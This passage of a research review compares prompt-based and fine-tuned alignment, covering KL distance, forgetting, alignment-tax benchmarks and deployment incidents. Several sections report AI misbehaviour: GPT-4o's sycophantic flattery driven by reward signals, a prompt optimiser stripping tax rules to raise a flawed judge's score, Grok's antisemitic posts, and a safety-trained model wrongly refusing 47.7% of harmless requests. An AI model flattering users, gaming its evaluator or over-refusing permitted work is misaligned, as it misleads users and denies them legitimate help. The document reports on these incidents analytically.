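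The results for individual datasets also depended on the judge. Krishnan and colleagues developed the system with a Gemma model as the judge. With Gemma as the proposer, the spec won 29% of comparisons with DPO on general helpfulness under the Gemma judge and 58% under GLM-5.1. On factual humility, it won 93% and 68%. The averages over all seven datasets were much closer, at 65% and 69%, so the overall advantage seems more reliable than the result for any one dataset.

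The researchers checked their judge, GLM-5.1, against the preferences recorded in the datasets. It matched them on 60% of 20 factual humility pairs, 70% of 20 mathematics pairs, 65% of 40 technical questions and 75% of 40 general requests. The researchers describe this accuracy as clearly above chance, but random guessing would get at least 12 of 20 pairs right about a quarter of the time. On therapy responses, the judge gave a usable verdict for only about 30% of pairs. There was no human evaluation. Even the code and mathematics results are the judge's preferences, although both subjects can be checked objectively.

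Longer responses don't seem to explain the wins. Correcting for length changed the spec's win rates by at most 6 points, and DPO's win rates against the unchanged model by at most 9, without reversing any result.

When the prompt presented the same rules as a numbered list instead of a description of an expert assistant, the system's average win rate against DPO on five datasets fell from 0.70 to 0.47 under the Gemma judge. For therapy responses, it fell from 0.60 to 0.11. The researchers chose the description format and the number of pairs using win rates against DPO on these same datasets, so some of the advantage over DPO may be luck.

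Krishnan and colleagues trained DPO with one recipe, with no comparable search. The recipe used three passes through the data and a penalty of λ = 0.1, and it updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The resulting model beat the unchanged one on every dataset. But earlier experiments found that DPO's quality can peak partway through training, so another stopping point or penalty might have given better responses. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning.

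The difference in data is also smaller than 20 pairs against 1,000 suggests, because the proposers were capable models, with between 31 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and could add prior knowledge of good code or good therapy. DPO had only the labelled pairs and its starting model. The study is good evidence that a developer with few labels and a narrow task should try a compiled prompt first, but weaker evidence that prompting extracts more from preference data than training does.

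### The same samples in a context and in a gradient step

Giving a context and a training update exactly the same information removes some of these differences. Kaneko and Baldwin took eight outputs and their scores, and either listed them in the context or used them for a single step of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes each sampled output more or less likely according to its score. They then recorded how the log-probability of each output changed.

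The researchers compared the two sets of changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 if both point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It was above 0.45 for every model and task. When the researchers varied the step size and used either four or eight outputs, averages over models and tasks ranged from 0.41 to 0.55.

These values show a real but partial resemblance. At a similarity of 0.45, only about 20% of the squared size of one change lies along the direction of the other. Random directions would often give similarities of around 0.35, positive or negative, for any single list of eight outputs, but these would average out to near zero over the 100 prompts that Kaneko and Baldwin tested.

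Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the changes. If the context had changed every log-probability 100 times as much as the gradient step did, or a hundredth as much, the result would be the same. The experiment therefore can't show which method drifts less. A single gradient step is also very different from a full training run.

Other tests confirm that the models used the scores. Outputs with higher scores tended to gain more probability, and this correlation vanished when the researchers shuffled the scores. The rank correlation was highest in the largest model, Llama-3-70B (0.71 on reading comprehension and 0.74 on mathematics), and lowest in Qwen3-4B (0.49 and 0.52). Halving the output of the attention heads that tracked the scores weakened the correlation by 31–42%, while halving the output of random heads weakened it by at most 4%.

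Repeating the process over ten rounds improved the outputs, but most of the gain came in the early rounds before levelling off. On reading comprehension, the average score rose by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the context gave scores as decimals, and by only 0.02 when it listed the outputs without scores. The context might have reached the limit of its influence, or the model might have had few better answers left to find. Kaneko and Baldwin didn't measure KL divergence in these models, so the plateau isn't evidence that the distance from the starting model stopped growing.

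These tasks were scored against known answers. That makes the tasks a good test of whether a model can use feedback, but a poor test of over-optimisation, which requires a score that can rise while quality falls.

### Distance at equal gain

The studies leave different parts of the comparison unmeasured:

| Study | Preference gain | KL divergence | Separate check on quality | General capability |
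|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Scores from GPT-4 and ChatGPT | Tuned models only | Human comparisons of some responses | Individual examples |
| Wang and colleagues | Not tested | Trained models, by position | Correct answers | Mathematics and coding only |
| Zhu and colleagues | Win rates from GPT-4 Turbo | OPAD and PPO, by position | Overlap with human summaries | Not tested |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Win rates from GLM-5.1 | Not measured | No human evaluation | Not tested |
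| Kaneko and Baldwin | Not tested | Theoretical limit only | Known answers | Not tested |

None of these studies compares KL divergence at equal preference gain. The spec experiment would be the easiest to extend, because the prompt and DPO started from the same open-weight model and improved on it by nearly the same amount on average. Researchers could save DPO models at several points in training and, for each dataset, pick the one whose win rate against the unchanged model matches the spec's. They could then measure the KL divergence of both the prompted model and the chosen DPO model from the unchanged model on the same instructions, and ask people to judge the responses.

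## Benchmark evidence on loss of general capability

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as a difference between a model's scores on general tests:

tax = score before alignment − score after alignment

Researchers measure loss of general capability by subtracting a model's benchmark score after alignment from its score before, so a positive result means that the model got worse. They can get very different results for the same alignment method, depending on which model they use as the baseline, which benchmarks they choose and how they score the answers.

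The remedy that Ouyang and colleagues used in 2022, mixing pretraining updates into RLHF, is a form of replay. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) classifies the method from *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024) as model merging, which means averaging the weights of different versions of a model, such as those from before and after alignment. Newer studies still compare their methods with replay and merging.

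### How a tax can appear or disappear

Sun, Zhang and their co-authors started from instruction-tuned models that developers had already aligned, so their figures exclude any capability lost during that earlier alignment. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supervised fine-tuning on safety data, followed by DPO. The model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit, fell from 67.3 to 57.1 after fine-tuning and to 43.3 after DPO. DPO accounted for 13.9 points of the 24.0-point drop.

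*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts only losses, so its alignment tax is zero if the model improves. This is reasonable for an overall average, but applying it to each test separately would turn noise into a tax. If alignment changed nothing and each measured difference had a standard deviation of 2 points, about half the tests would show a loss and the average tax would be 0.8 points.

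The choice of model and test can matter even more. These are the scores from Sun and Zhang's team before and after DPO on the same safety data:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 71.1 | 66.2 | 73.5 | 73.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22.9 | 23.6 | 34.2 | 31.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 67.3 | 41.2 | 64.3 | 63.2 |
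| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

The measured loss of general capability depends on the model and the benchmark. Qwen showed no loss on MMLU, while Llama showed a severe loss on IFEval. But Llama also gained more on StrongReject, a test of refusing harmful requests, where it rose by 41 points and Qwen by 19, so the difference in capability loss doesn't prove that Llama is more fragile.

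Llama's GPQA score didn't fall, but it had little room to fall because it was already at the level of random guessing. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing gets about 25%.

Scores can also fall because a model stops giving answers that the scoring program can use. In another run, the researchers put Llama through both stages of safety training but updated only a small set of added weights. Its GPQA score dropped to 10.3, which is worse than random guessing, so much of the drop probably came from refusals or answers in the wrong format rather than lost knowledge. Its IFEval score fell to 16.8, which also suggests a change in how the model responded.

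Suppose a model gets 70% of a test right, and alignment then makes it refuse a fifth of the questions, chosen at random. Its score falls to 56%, although it still gets 70% of the questions it answers right. Reporting the refusal rate alongside the accuracy would show that refusals caused the drop. In practice, the refused questions are rarely a random sample, so accuracy on the rest may not be comparable with accuracy on the full test.

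### Forgetting and distance

If distance from the reference model predicted the loss of general capability, developers could monitor that distance during training without having to guess which abilities to test. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found such a relationship in *RL's Razor*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared SFT with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. DeepSeek R1 supplied the SFT answers for mathematics, and GPT-4o supplied those for chemistry.

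Six general benchmarks, covering commonsense, truthfulness, knowledge, instruction following and coding, measured what the language models forgot. The robot model was tested on whether it could still open and close drawers.

A lightly trained model forgets little but may also learn little, so comparing one SFT run with one reinforcement learning run would have been misleading. Shenfeld and colleagues instead trained dozens of language models. For SFT, they varied the learning rate over five values and the batch size over four, with two schedules and one or two passes through the data. For reinforcement learning, they tried five learning rates and one or two updates per batch of samples. They then plotted accuracy on the new task against accuracy on the old ones and compared each method's best trade-offs. The studies of prompting and fine-tuning lack this kind of comparison at equal gain on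 the new task.

General benchmark scores hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task, but they fell with SFT. The fall was steepest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large drops. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters started with better general scores, but they still lost much of their general ability by the time SFT had brought them to high accuracy on chemistry.

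The best predictor of forgetting was D(reference‖aligned), averaged over prompts from the new task. To test this, the researchers used a small network that labelled pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. They fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They did about 500 runs per method, including models saved partway through training in the count.

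| Predictor of forgetting in the small network | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| D(reference‖aligned) | 0.96 |
| D(aligned‖reference) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Size of weight changes (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |

The two directions of KL divergence predicted forgetting almost equally well, and both did far better than the size of the weight changes. A model can therefore change its weights a lot and forget little, or the reverse. In the language models, D(reference‖aligned) explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in estimating distance and accuracy, which is plausible, but other causes are possible.

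They also acknowledge that a drop on a benchmark may only reflect a change of format. To check for a deeper change, they compared how each model represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means the relations between paragraphs are unchanged, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, at similar accuracy on the new task. This makes it less likely that the drop is only a formatting problem, although a model could rearrange its representations without losing any ability.

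### Why training on a model's own responses moves it less

The digit task shows how two equally accurate policies can be at very different distances from the original. Suppose that, for a picture of an even digit, the original network gives each even label a probability of 0.16 and each odd label 0.04, so it is right 80% of the time. Now compare two policies that are right 99% of the time:

| | Spreads its answers | Almost always answers "0" |
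|---|---|---|
| Probability of "0" | 0.198 | 0.98 |
| Probability of each other even label | 0.198 | 0.0025 |
| Probability of each odd label | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| D(reference‖aligned), nats | 0.43 | 2.97 |
| D(aligned‖reference), nats | 0.18 | 1.70 |

SFT moves the network towards the labels it is given. In one version of the experiment, every even digit was labelled 0, and training on those labels leads to the distant policy. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and rewards all the correct ones, so it tends to keep their relative frequencies.

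Shenfeld and colleagues prove an idealised version of this. Discarding a model's wrong answers leaves the distribution with the smallest D(aligned‖reference) of any policy that is always right. In the example, that distance is 0.22 nats by the log(1/w) rule for sampling until a response passes, compared with 1.83 nats for always answering "0". Under suitable conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest always-correct policy that the model can represent.

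The proof doesn't fully explain the forgetting curve, because the proof uses D(aligned‖reference) and the curve uses D(reference‖aligned). D(reference‖aligned) is infinite if the aligned policy never makes a mistake but the reference policy sometimes does. The measured values are finite only because trained networks don't give any answer a probability of exactly zero.

An experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues supports the general idea more directly. For the digit task, they calculated the always-correct distribution closest to the network's original one and used it to produce labels for SFT. The resulting networks forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning. So forgetting depended on how far the labels pulled the network from its starting point, not on the use of SFT itself.

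The study also compared four training methods on the chemistry task to test whether reinforcement learning's advantage came from penalising wrong answers. A version that learned only from its own correct answers did about as well as GRPO, which also learns from mistakes. SimPO, a relative of DPO that trains on fixed pairs of good and bad answers, forgot about as much as SFT. DPO also uses fixed pairs, so it may have the same weakness.

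Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with other tasks and models. They trained four Llama and Qwen instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. They tested each model on the tasks it hadn't trained on, and on mathematics and two safety benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the target task with no noticeable loss elsewhere. SFT caused more forgetting. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but left the model less accurate on the target task, even after more passes through the data.

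Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their reinforcement learning runs, except for Llama on instruction following. This agrees with the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, who used no penalty. It suggests that the source of the training responses matters more than an explicit KL penalty.

Chen and colleagues used bell curves to examine why reinforcement learning can forget less than SFT, with one curve representing old knowledge and another representing the new task. Reinforcement learning minimises D(trained‖target), which tends to concentrate a policy on part of the target distribution, so it might be expected to lose old abilities faster than SFT, which minimises D(target‖trained). When the trained policy was a single curve that had to stretch or move, the reinforcement learning objective did forget slightly more, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old curve compared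 with 0.64 for the SFT objective. When the policy had a separate curve for the new task, it could move that curve and leave the old one alone. The SFT objective then lost 0.12, while the reinforcement learning objective kept the old curve largely intact. A language model has many kinds of behaviour, so the second case is probably closer to reality, but this is only an analogy.

They also tried SFT on correct answers from the initial model itself, and the model forgot much more than it did with reinforcement learning for a similar gain. Distance alone doesn't explain this result, because by the argument above, such answers come from the closest always-correct policy. The forgetting may be because a finite set of answers represents that policy poorly. If training repeats the same answer to a question, the model may learn to give that exact answer and drop other good ones. Generating new answers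 at the start of each pass substantially reduced the forgetting, which fits this explanation.

These studies are less reassuring about RLHF than their results suggest. They mostly used checkable rewards, and a policy that is always right can't increase its reward by moving further from the initial model. A reward model gives graded scores, so a policy can keep increasing its reward by favouring ever rarer responses that score slightly higher. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the policy kept moving away from the initial model when there was no KL penalty. Sampling from the current model slows the drift at each step, but training against a learned preference still has no natural stopping point.

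The forgetting law also concerns changes to weights. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test it on prompts, and there are reasons to doubt that it would apply to them. Training on chemistry changes weights that the model also uses for coding, whereas a prompt does not change them. An instruction to answer in French can move a model by several nats without obviously harming its arithmetic, while a smaller shift towards agreeing with the user might ruin its answers to leading questions. Researchers could test the law on prompts by measuring how far many different prompts move a model on one task, then checking whether that distance predicts its accuracy on other tasks with the prompts still in place.

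### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. Training them to refuse harmful requests often makes them worse at mathematics and coding, a loss known as the safety tax. Yichen Sun and colleagues measured it on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which averaged 65.5 on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. After safety training with each of five existing methods, the average was between 60.0 and 63.5, a loss of 2.0 to 5.6 points. Two of the methods, PPO and GRPO with a reward for safe responses, train on the model's own samples, and this didn't prevent the tax.

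The researchers' own method, SAVeR², trains the model to judge whether a request is harmful as part of its reasoning, and they say it effectively eliminates the tax. The average score was 0.7 points lower for the 7-billion-parameter model, 1.5 points higher for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.5 points higher for the 14-billion-parameter model. These changes are small, and one of the mathematics tests has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes its score by 3.3 points. But the 7-billion-parameter model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7, a drop that barely shows in the average.

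SAVeR² trains on mathematics, coding and general questions alongside the safety data. A net tax near zero could therefore mean that safety training did no harm, or that training on the other questions offset the harm. Distinguishing the two would require a comparison with a model trained on the same questions without the safety data.

Mathematics and coding tests don't show how often a model refuses harmless requests. On prompts that look dangerous but aren't, the original 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 4.7%. After SAVeR² training, it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless requests to the training data reduced this to 22.3% but slightly lowered safety scores. The safety scores in the paper's main comparison match the version trained without those requests, so the model that seemed to have kept nearly all its reasoning ability was probably the one that wrongly refused 47.7%.

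### Reducing the loss by choosing data or changing gradients

Kim and colleagues looked for the preference pairs that do the most damage in DPO. They split a public dataset of helpful and harmless responses into five equal groups by how strongly the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already favoured one response in each pair over the other. They then trained a separate model on each group and averaged its scores on five general tests. Training on the group with the weakest preferences lowered the average by 0.08 points, while training on the group with the strongest lowered it by 3.48 points and also improved alignment less.

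They suggest that the model learns little from pairs it already ranks correctly, while pairs it very confidently ranks wrongly force large changes. Pairs with a large difference in length were also more harmful, with a loss of 2.19 points compared with 0.38 for the pairs closest in length. All the groups were the same size, so the amount of data doesn't explain these differences.

The amount of data explains most of their headline result, however. These are the results for Llama on the harmlessness data:

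| Training data | Loss of general capability, points | Gain in alignment, points |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| Selected 5% | 0.93 | 10.82 |

Training on a random 5% of the pairs avoided four-fifths of the loss in general capability and kept four-fifths of the gain in alignment. Selecting the pairs carefully reduced the loss only slightly further, and its main benefit was a larger gain in alignment. Training on fewer pairs resembles stopping DPO early, which the experiments on over-optimisation also supported.

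Kim and colleagues measured alignment as the share of test pairs in which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This is weak evidence about the responses the model would write. Rafailov and colleagues found that a similar measure didn't predict the quality of a model's own summaries. The model trained on the selected pairs may therefore rank responses better without writing better ones.

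Another remedy, gradient projection, changes the training step. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the safety gradient would change them by 3 and 4. If the loss on general tasks depends only on the first weight, projection removes the 3 and keeps the 4. The safety step then leaves general ability unchanged, at least if it is very small.

Guanglong Sun and colleagues use 100 to 200 examples each of helpful and truthful responses to estimate which directions to protect, and update the estimate every few steps. They remove any part of the safety gradient along those directions. SAVeR² removes the overlap only when the safety step would make reasoning worse. Both methods protect only the abilities represented in the reference data. Qwen's SimpleQA score fell from 3.3 to 1.9 after DPO when Sun's team protected helpfulness alone, but only to 3.2 when they protected truthfulness.

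Projection can recover much of the general capability lost in safety training. Llama's IFEval score after DPO was 63.8 with projection and 41.2 without it, and projection returned its MMLU score to its original level. But the model was also less safe on StrongReject, scoring 85.9 instead of 97.7. Replay, which mixes in general data, kept IFEval at 64.5 but raised StrongReject only from 56.6 to 57.3, so the model kept its abilities largely because it gained so little safety on that test.

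An average over safety and capability can hide all this. Guanglong Sun's team report that projection raised Qwen's average gain from 34.0% to 42.7% when they used SFT followed by DPO. This figure averages the percentage changes on ten tests, and 7.5 points of the increase come from SimpleQA alone. Qwen answered 3.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly with projection and 0.5% without, a small difference in absolute terms but a large one relative to the original score of 3.3%. The researchers advise readers to rely on the individual scores.

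### When alignment training costs nothing

In the OpenAI study *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found no loss on the capability tests they ran. They wrote conversations that test traits such as honesty, fairness, caution about risk and openness to correction. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data, and the rest were ordinary tasks. They trained a second model from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power, but only on ordinary tasks.

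| Test | Ordinary tasks only | With 5% beneficial traits | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.022 to 0.071 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 0.662 | 0.710 | −0.011 to 0.107 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.234 | 0.305 | 0.048 to 0.094 |
| Instruction following | 0.164 | 0.176 | −0.035 to 0.059 |

The model with the trait data also did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users. It isn't obvious why conversations about honesty should improve software engineering. Two training runs can end up with different abilities by chance, and intervals that reflect only the choice of test questions wouldn't include this variation. The capability results are good evidence against a large loss of capability, but weaker evidence that trait training makes models more capable.

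The result from Jagadeesh and colleagues is compatible with the losses in the other studies. Guanglong Sun's team and Kim and colleagues compared a model with itself before training, whereas Jagadeesh and colleagues compared two ways of using the same training budget. Both of their runs would have made the model worse if it had scored 0.80 on GPQA beforehand, and better if it had scored 0.60. The published comparison would be the same in either case, and the trait data would appear to cause no loss.

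The training also differed. The 95% of tasks that were ordinary could have maintained general ability, as replay does, and reinforcement learning used the model's own responses. DPO on safety pairs alone has neither advantage. A developer could therefore see a substantial loss of general capability from a separate round of safety training and none from mixing a little alignment data into a larger run.

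The model with the trait data refused more often than the other model, at 2.7% compared with 1.5% on everyday conversations and 23.9% compared with 13.2% on the alignment tests, though refusing was sometimes the right response on those tests. To check that refusals didn't explain the better alignment scores, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases in which neither model refused. The model with the trait data still did better on 19 of 20 tests. Capability studies could use the same check to separate a loss of knowledge from an unwillingness to answer.

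Developers can also add alignment data during pretraining, when there is no finished model to use as a baseline. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in difficult situations. On questions related to these documents, this model chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without them. Adding alignment data during pretraining lowered the average score on seven capability tests by at most 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal tax, although most of the safety methods that Yichen Sun's team set out to improve on lowered capability by about as much.

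### What a prompt suppresses

A prompt can't erase an ability, but it can suppress one for as long as it is present.

Jagadeesh and colleagues measured how much a prompt can change a model's score on health questions by putting different instructions before conversations from five health and mental-health tests. The model trained on ordinary tasks scored 0.395 with no extra instruction, 0.144 when told to give bad medical guidance, and 0.483 when told to give careful, safety-conscious guidance. The weights were the same each time, but the harmful instruction cut the score by more than half and the careful one raised it above the default.

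These scores don't quite measure the alignment tax. The harmful prompt asked for poor answers, so the low score reflects instruction-following more than an accidental side effect. The tests also mix medical accuracy with safety. The careful prompt improved performance on its own subject, but we can't infer from that whether it would affect coding or mathematics.

The researchers also fine-tuned a different version of the model to give bad medical advice. Its score fell by 0.35 on HealthBench, a test of health answers, and by 0.36 on a general test of misalignment, so the damage had spread well beyond medicine. It also couldn't be undone by deleting an instruction. A harmful prompt might also affect other subjects while it is present, but the health scores don't measure this.

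Prompts meant to improve a model's behaviour can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues found this with a system prompt for warmth, and the extra URIAL examples that made Llama-2-7B safer also made its answers slightly less factual. Removing these prompts would restore the lost accuracy but also remove the warmth and extra safety.

With fine-tuning, it is harder to tell suppressed abilities from lost ones. If a fine-tuned model fails a science test, researchers can show it the expected answer format, make it choose one of the options, or check which option it assigns the highest probability. If its accuracy recovers, the knowledge was still there. If not, the knowledge may be lost, or researchers may need another way to elicit it. A score of 10.3% on four-option questions is worth checking this way because random guessing would average 25%.

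To measure properly how much general capability a model loses when prompted, researchers would give it the same general tests with and without the prompt. Tice and colleagues used this design for misalignment, testing their models with and without an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. Capability tests could add a version of the model fine-tuned to the same gain in preferred behaviour. Without such tests, we can't tell from the direct comparisons of prompting and tuning which preserves more reasoning and knowledge. The tests should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, since an instruction to be cautious could make a model refuse such requests without affecting its mathematics.

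Evaluators should also sample several answers to each question, because accuracy on a single answer doesn't reveal a loss of variety. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems on every attempt, and another always gives the same answers, of which 50 are right. Both score 50% on a single attempt. If a program can check the answers and each model gets ten attempts, the first will solve nearly all the problems and the second will still solve 50. A prompt that made a model's answers more uniform could likewise reduce the number of problems it solves in ten attempts without lowering its single-attempt score.

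## Observations from deployed systems

Benchmarks reveal only the losses that somebody thought to test for. Users of a popular product try far more than any test set covers, so an incident can show that a failure occurs in real use. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because companies often change several things at once and usually write their own accounts of what went wrong. None of the accounts discussed here gives a KL divergence.

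### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy in terms close to over-optimisation: a sycophantic model may exploit the quirks of the people judging it, so that its responses look better without being better.

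OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a ChatGPT update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

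Changing the balance between two reward signals can turn a penalised behaviour into a rewarded one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal subtracts 1 point for flattery and user ratings add 1.5. A flattering response loses 0.5 points overall if ratings make up 20% of the total reward, but gains 0.25 if they make up 50%. Under a KL penalty with λ = 0.1, the best policy would divide the odds of a flattering response by about 150 in the first case and multiply them by about 12 in the second.

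OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the new version based on the positive reaction from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

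The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem because they measured users' approval, which was also used to build the new reward signal. New users with the same weakness for flattery would have approved of the responses too.

OpenAI said in its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That makes short-term feedback the proxy reward and long-term satisfaction something like the gold reward. Neither post-mortem shows how these two rewards changed during training, so the incident is consistent with over-optimisation but does not prove it.

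By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the update was a mistake. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says was a quick way to mitigate much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI gives no measurements of the new prompt's effect, and the rollback followed too soon for outsiders to judge it. Restoring the old weights presumably also removed any improvements from the update.

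### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. *Groks instructies* reprints xAI's explanation in full, and the software blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes its central passage.

xAI traced the behaviour to old code that had begun adding 11 outdated instructions to Grok's context at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Staff noticed the bad responses the next morning and switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m., a little over 16 hours after the change. They then deleted the added instructions and removed the code. xAI said that the underlying language model had played no part and that its other services were unaffected.

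xAI ran ablations (removing parts of a system to see what changes) to find out which instructions were responsible. It blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

The added instructions about tone and engagement look harmless, and in replies to most posts they probably were. In a thread that already contained hate speech, they led Grok to reinforce it. Their effect therefore depended heavily on the rest of the context, and a test on ordinary posts might have found very little drift.

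xAI's account gives no sign that anyone had optimised these lines against a score. The incident is evidence of how far a few lines of context can move a model's behaviour, but not of over-optimisation.

These three lines may not have been the only cause. PBS's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X* reported that xAI had edited Grok's public system prompt over the preceding holiday weekend, telling Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On 8 July, Fortune (2025) reported that users had noticed Grok's answers moving to the right. xAI didn't mention this earlier edit in its explanation. PBS also named Grok's training material as a factor.

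After the antisemitic posts, xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt, so it evidently thought the line had contributed to the posts or was not worth the risk. Yet Grok 4's prompt allowed politically incorrect statements if they were well supported, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* noted.

The *New York Times* came closer to isolating the effect of the prompt. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using system prompts from different times. Given a prompt from May, Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, but it took a position when given one from July. If the reporters used the same underlying model throughout, the prompts alone explain the difference.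 However, the test measured political slant, not the hate speech that followed.

Grok had failed in a similar way two months earlier. On 14 May, someone changed its system prompt without authorisation, and Grok began posting about "white genocide". The Decoder reported that xAI restored the old prompt, promised to publish its prompts and planned a round-the-clock monitoring team. In July, the harmful text in the model's input came from old code instead of an edit to the main prompt. A readable prompt helps only if someone checks all the text the model receives.

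Grok's earlier output still caused problems after xAI deleted the instructions. During the July incident, Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", which became a viral meme. When users later asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and sometimes found the meme. xAI adjusted the prompts again to address this problem, and Willison quotes the company's explanation.

### A contract-review prompt

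Wahi reported a contract-review prompt that gained its judge's approval through stock phrases but did not make the agent any more precise at finding defects. The prompt ran in an internal production system, so outsiders cannot reproduce the result.

The system gave each case separate scores for whether the agent classified the clause correctly, quoted the right passage, and gave an explanation that matched a human reviewer's. A single combined score would have shown an improvement, but not that only the explanations had changed.

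Automatic rollback would not have caught this, because the system Wahi describes keeps an approved revision as long as the overall pass rate doesn't fall, and this revision raised it. Over roughly fifty rounds, the system's automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, and none of the 13 was rejected for imitating a judge's vocabulary.

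Another of Wahi's incidents fits the strict definition of over-optimisation better. The data wrongly labelled some non-compliant contracts as compliant, including one that lacked required tax clauses. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge counted this as an error. The optimiser then removed the tax rules from the prompt. The score went up and the agent got worse at its job, although no weights had changed. Wahi does not quantify the loss.

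### Goblins in the weights

Two accounts from 2026 trace their causes in more detail, one for a change to weights and one for changes to the context.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, usually in metaphors. The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that it was concentrated in responses to users who had chosen a playful style called "Nerdy". These made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

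The Nerdy system prompt's instruction to use playful language explained some of this. OpenAI then compared responses to the same training tasks, some containing the creature words and some not. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with those words.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of goblins became more common with the prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the model's responses also went into later supervised fine-tuning, which may have strengthened the habit. This was not a controlled experiment, because OpenAI did not train a second model without the reward. Still, the similar increases are good evidence that training on one kind of prompt changed behaviour on others.

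OpenAI retired the Nerdy style in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy style but used creature words even more often than GPT-5.4. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction to avoid these words, which suppresses the habit without removing it from the weights. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature words back.

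Goblins do little harm, and OpenAI reports no fall in overall quality. A less amusing habit could presumably spread in the same way.

### A word limit in Claude Code

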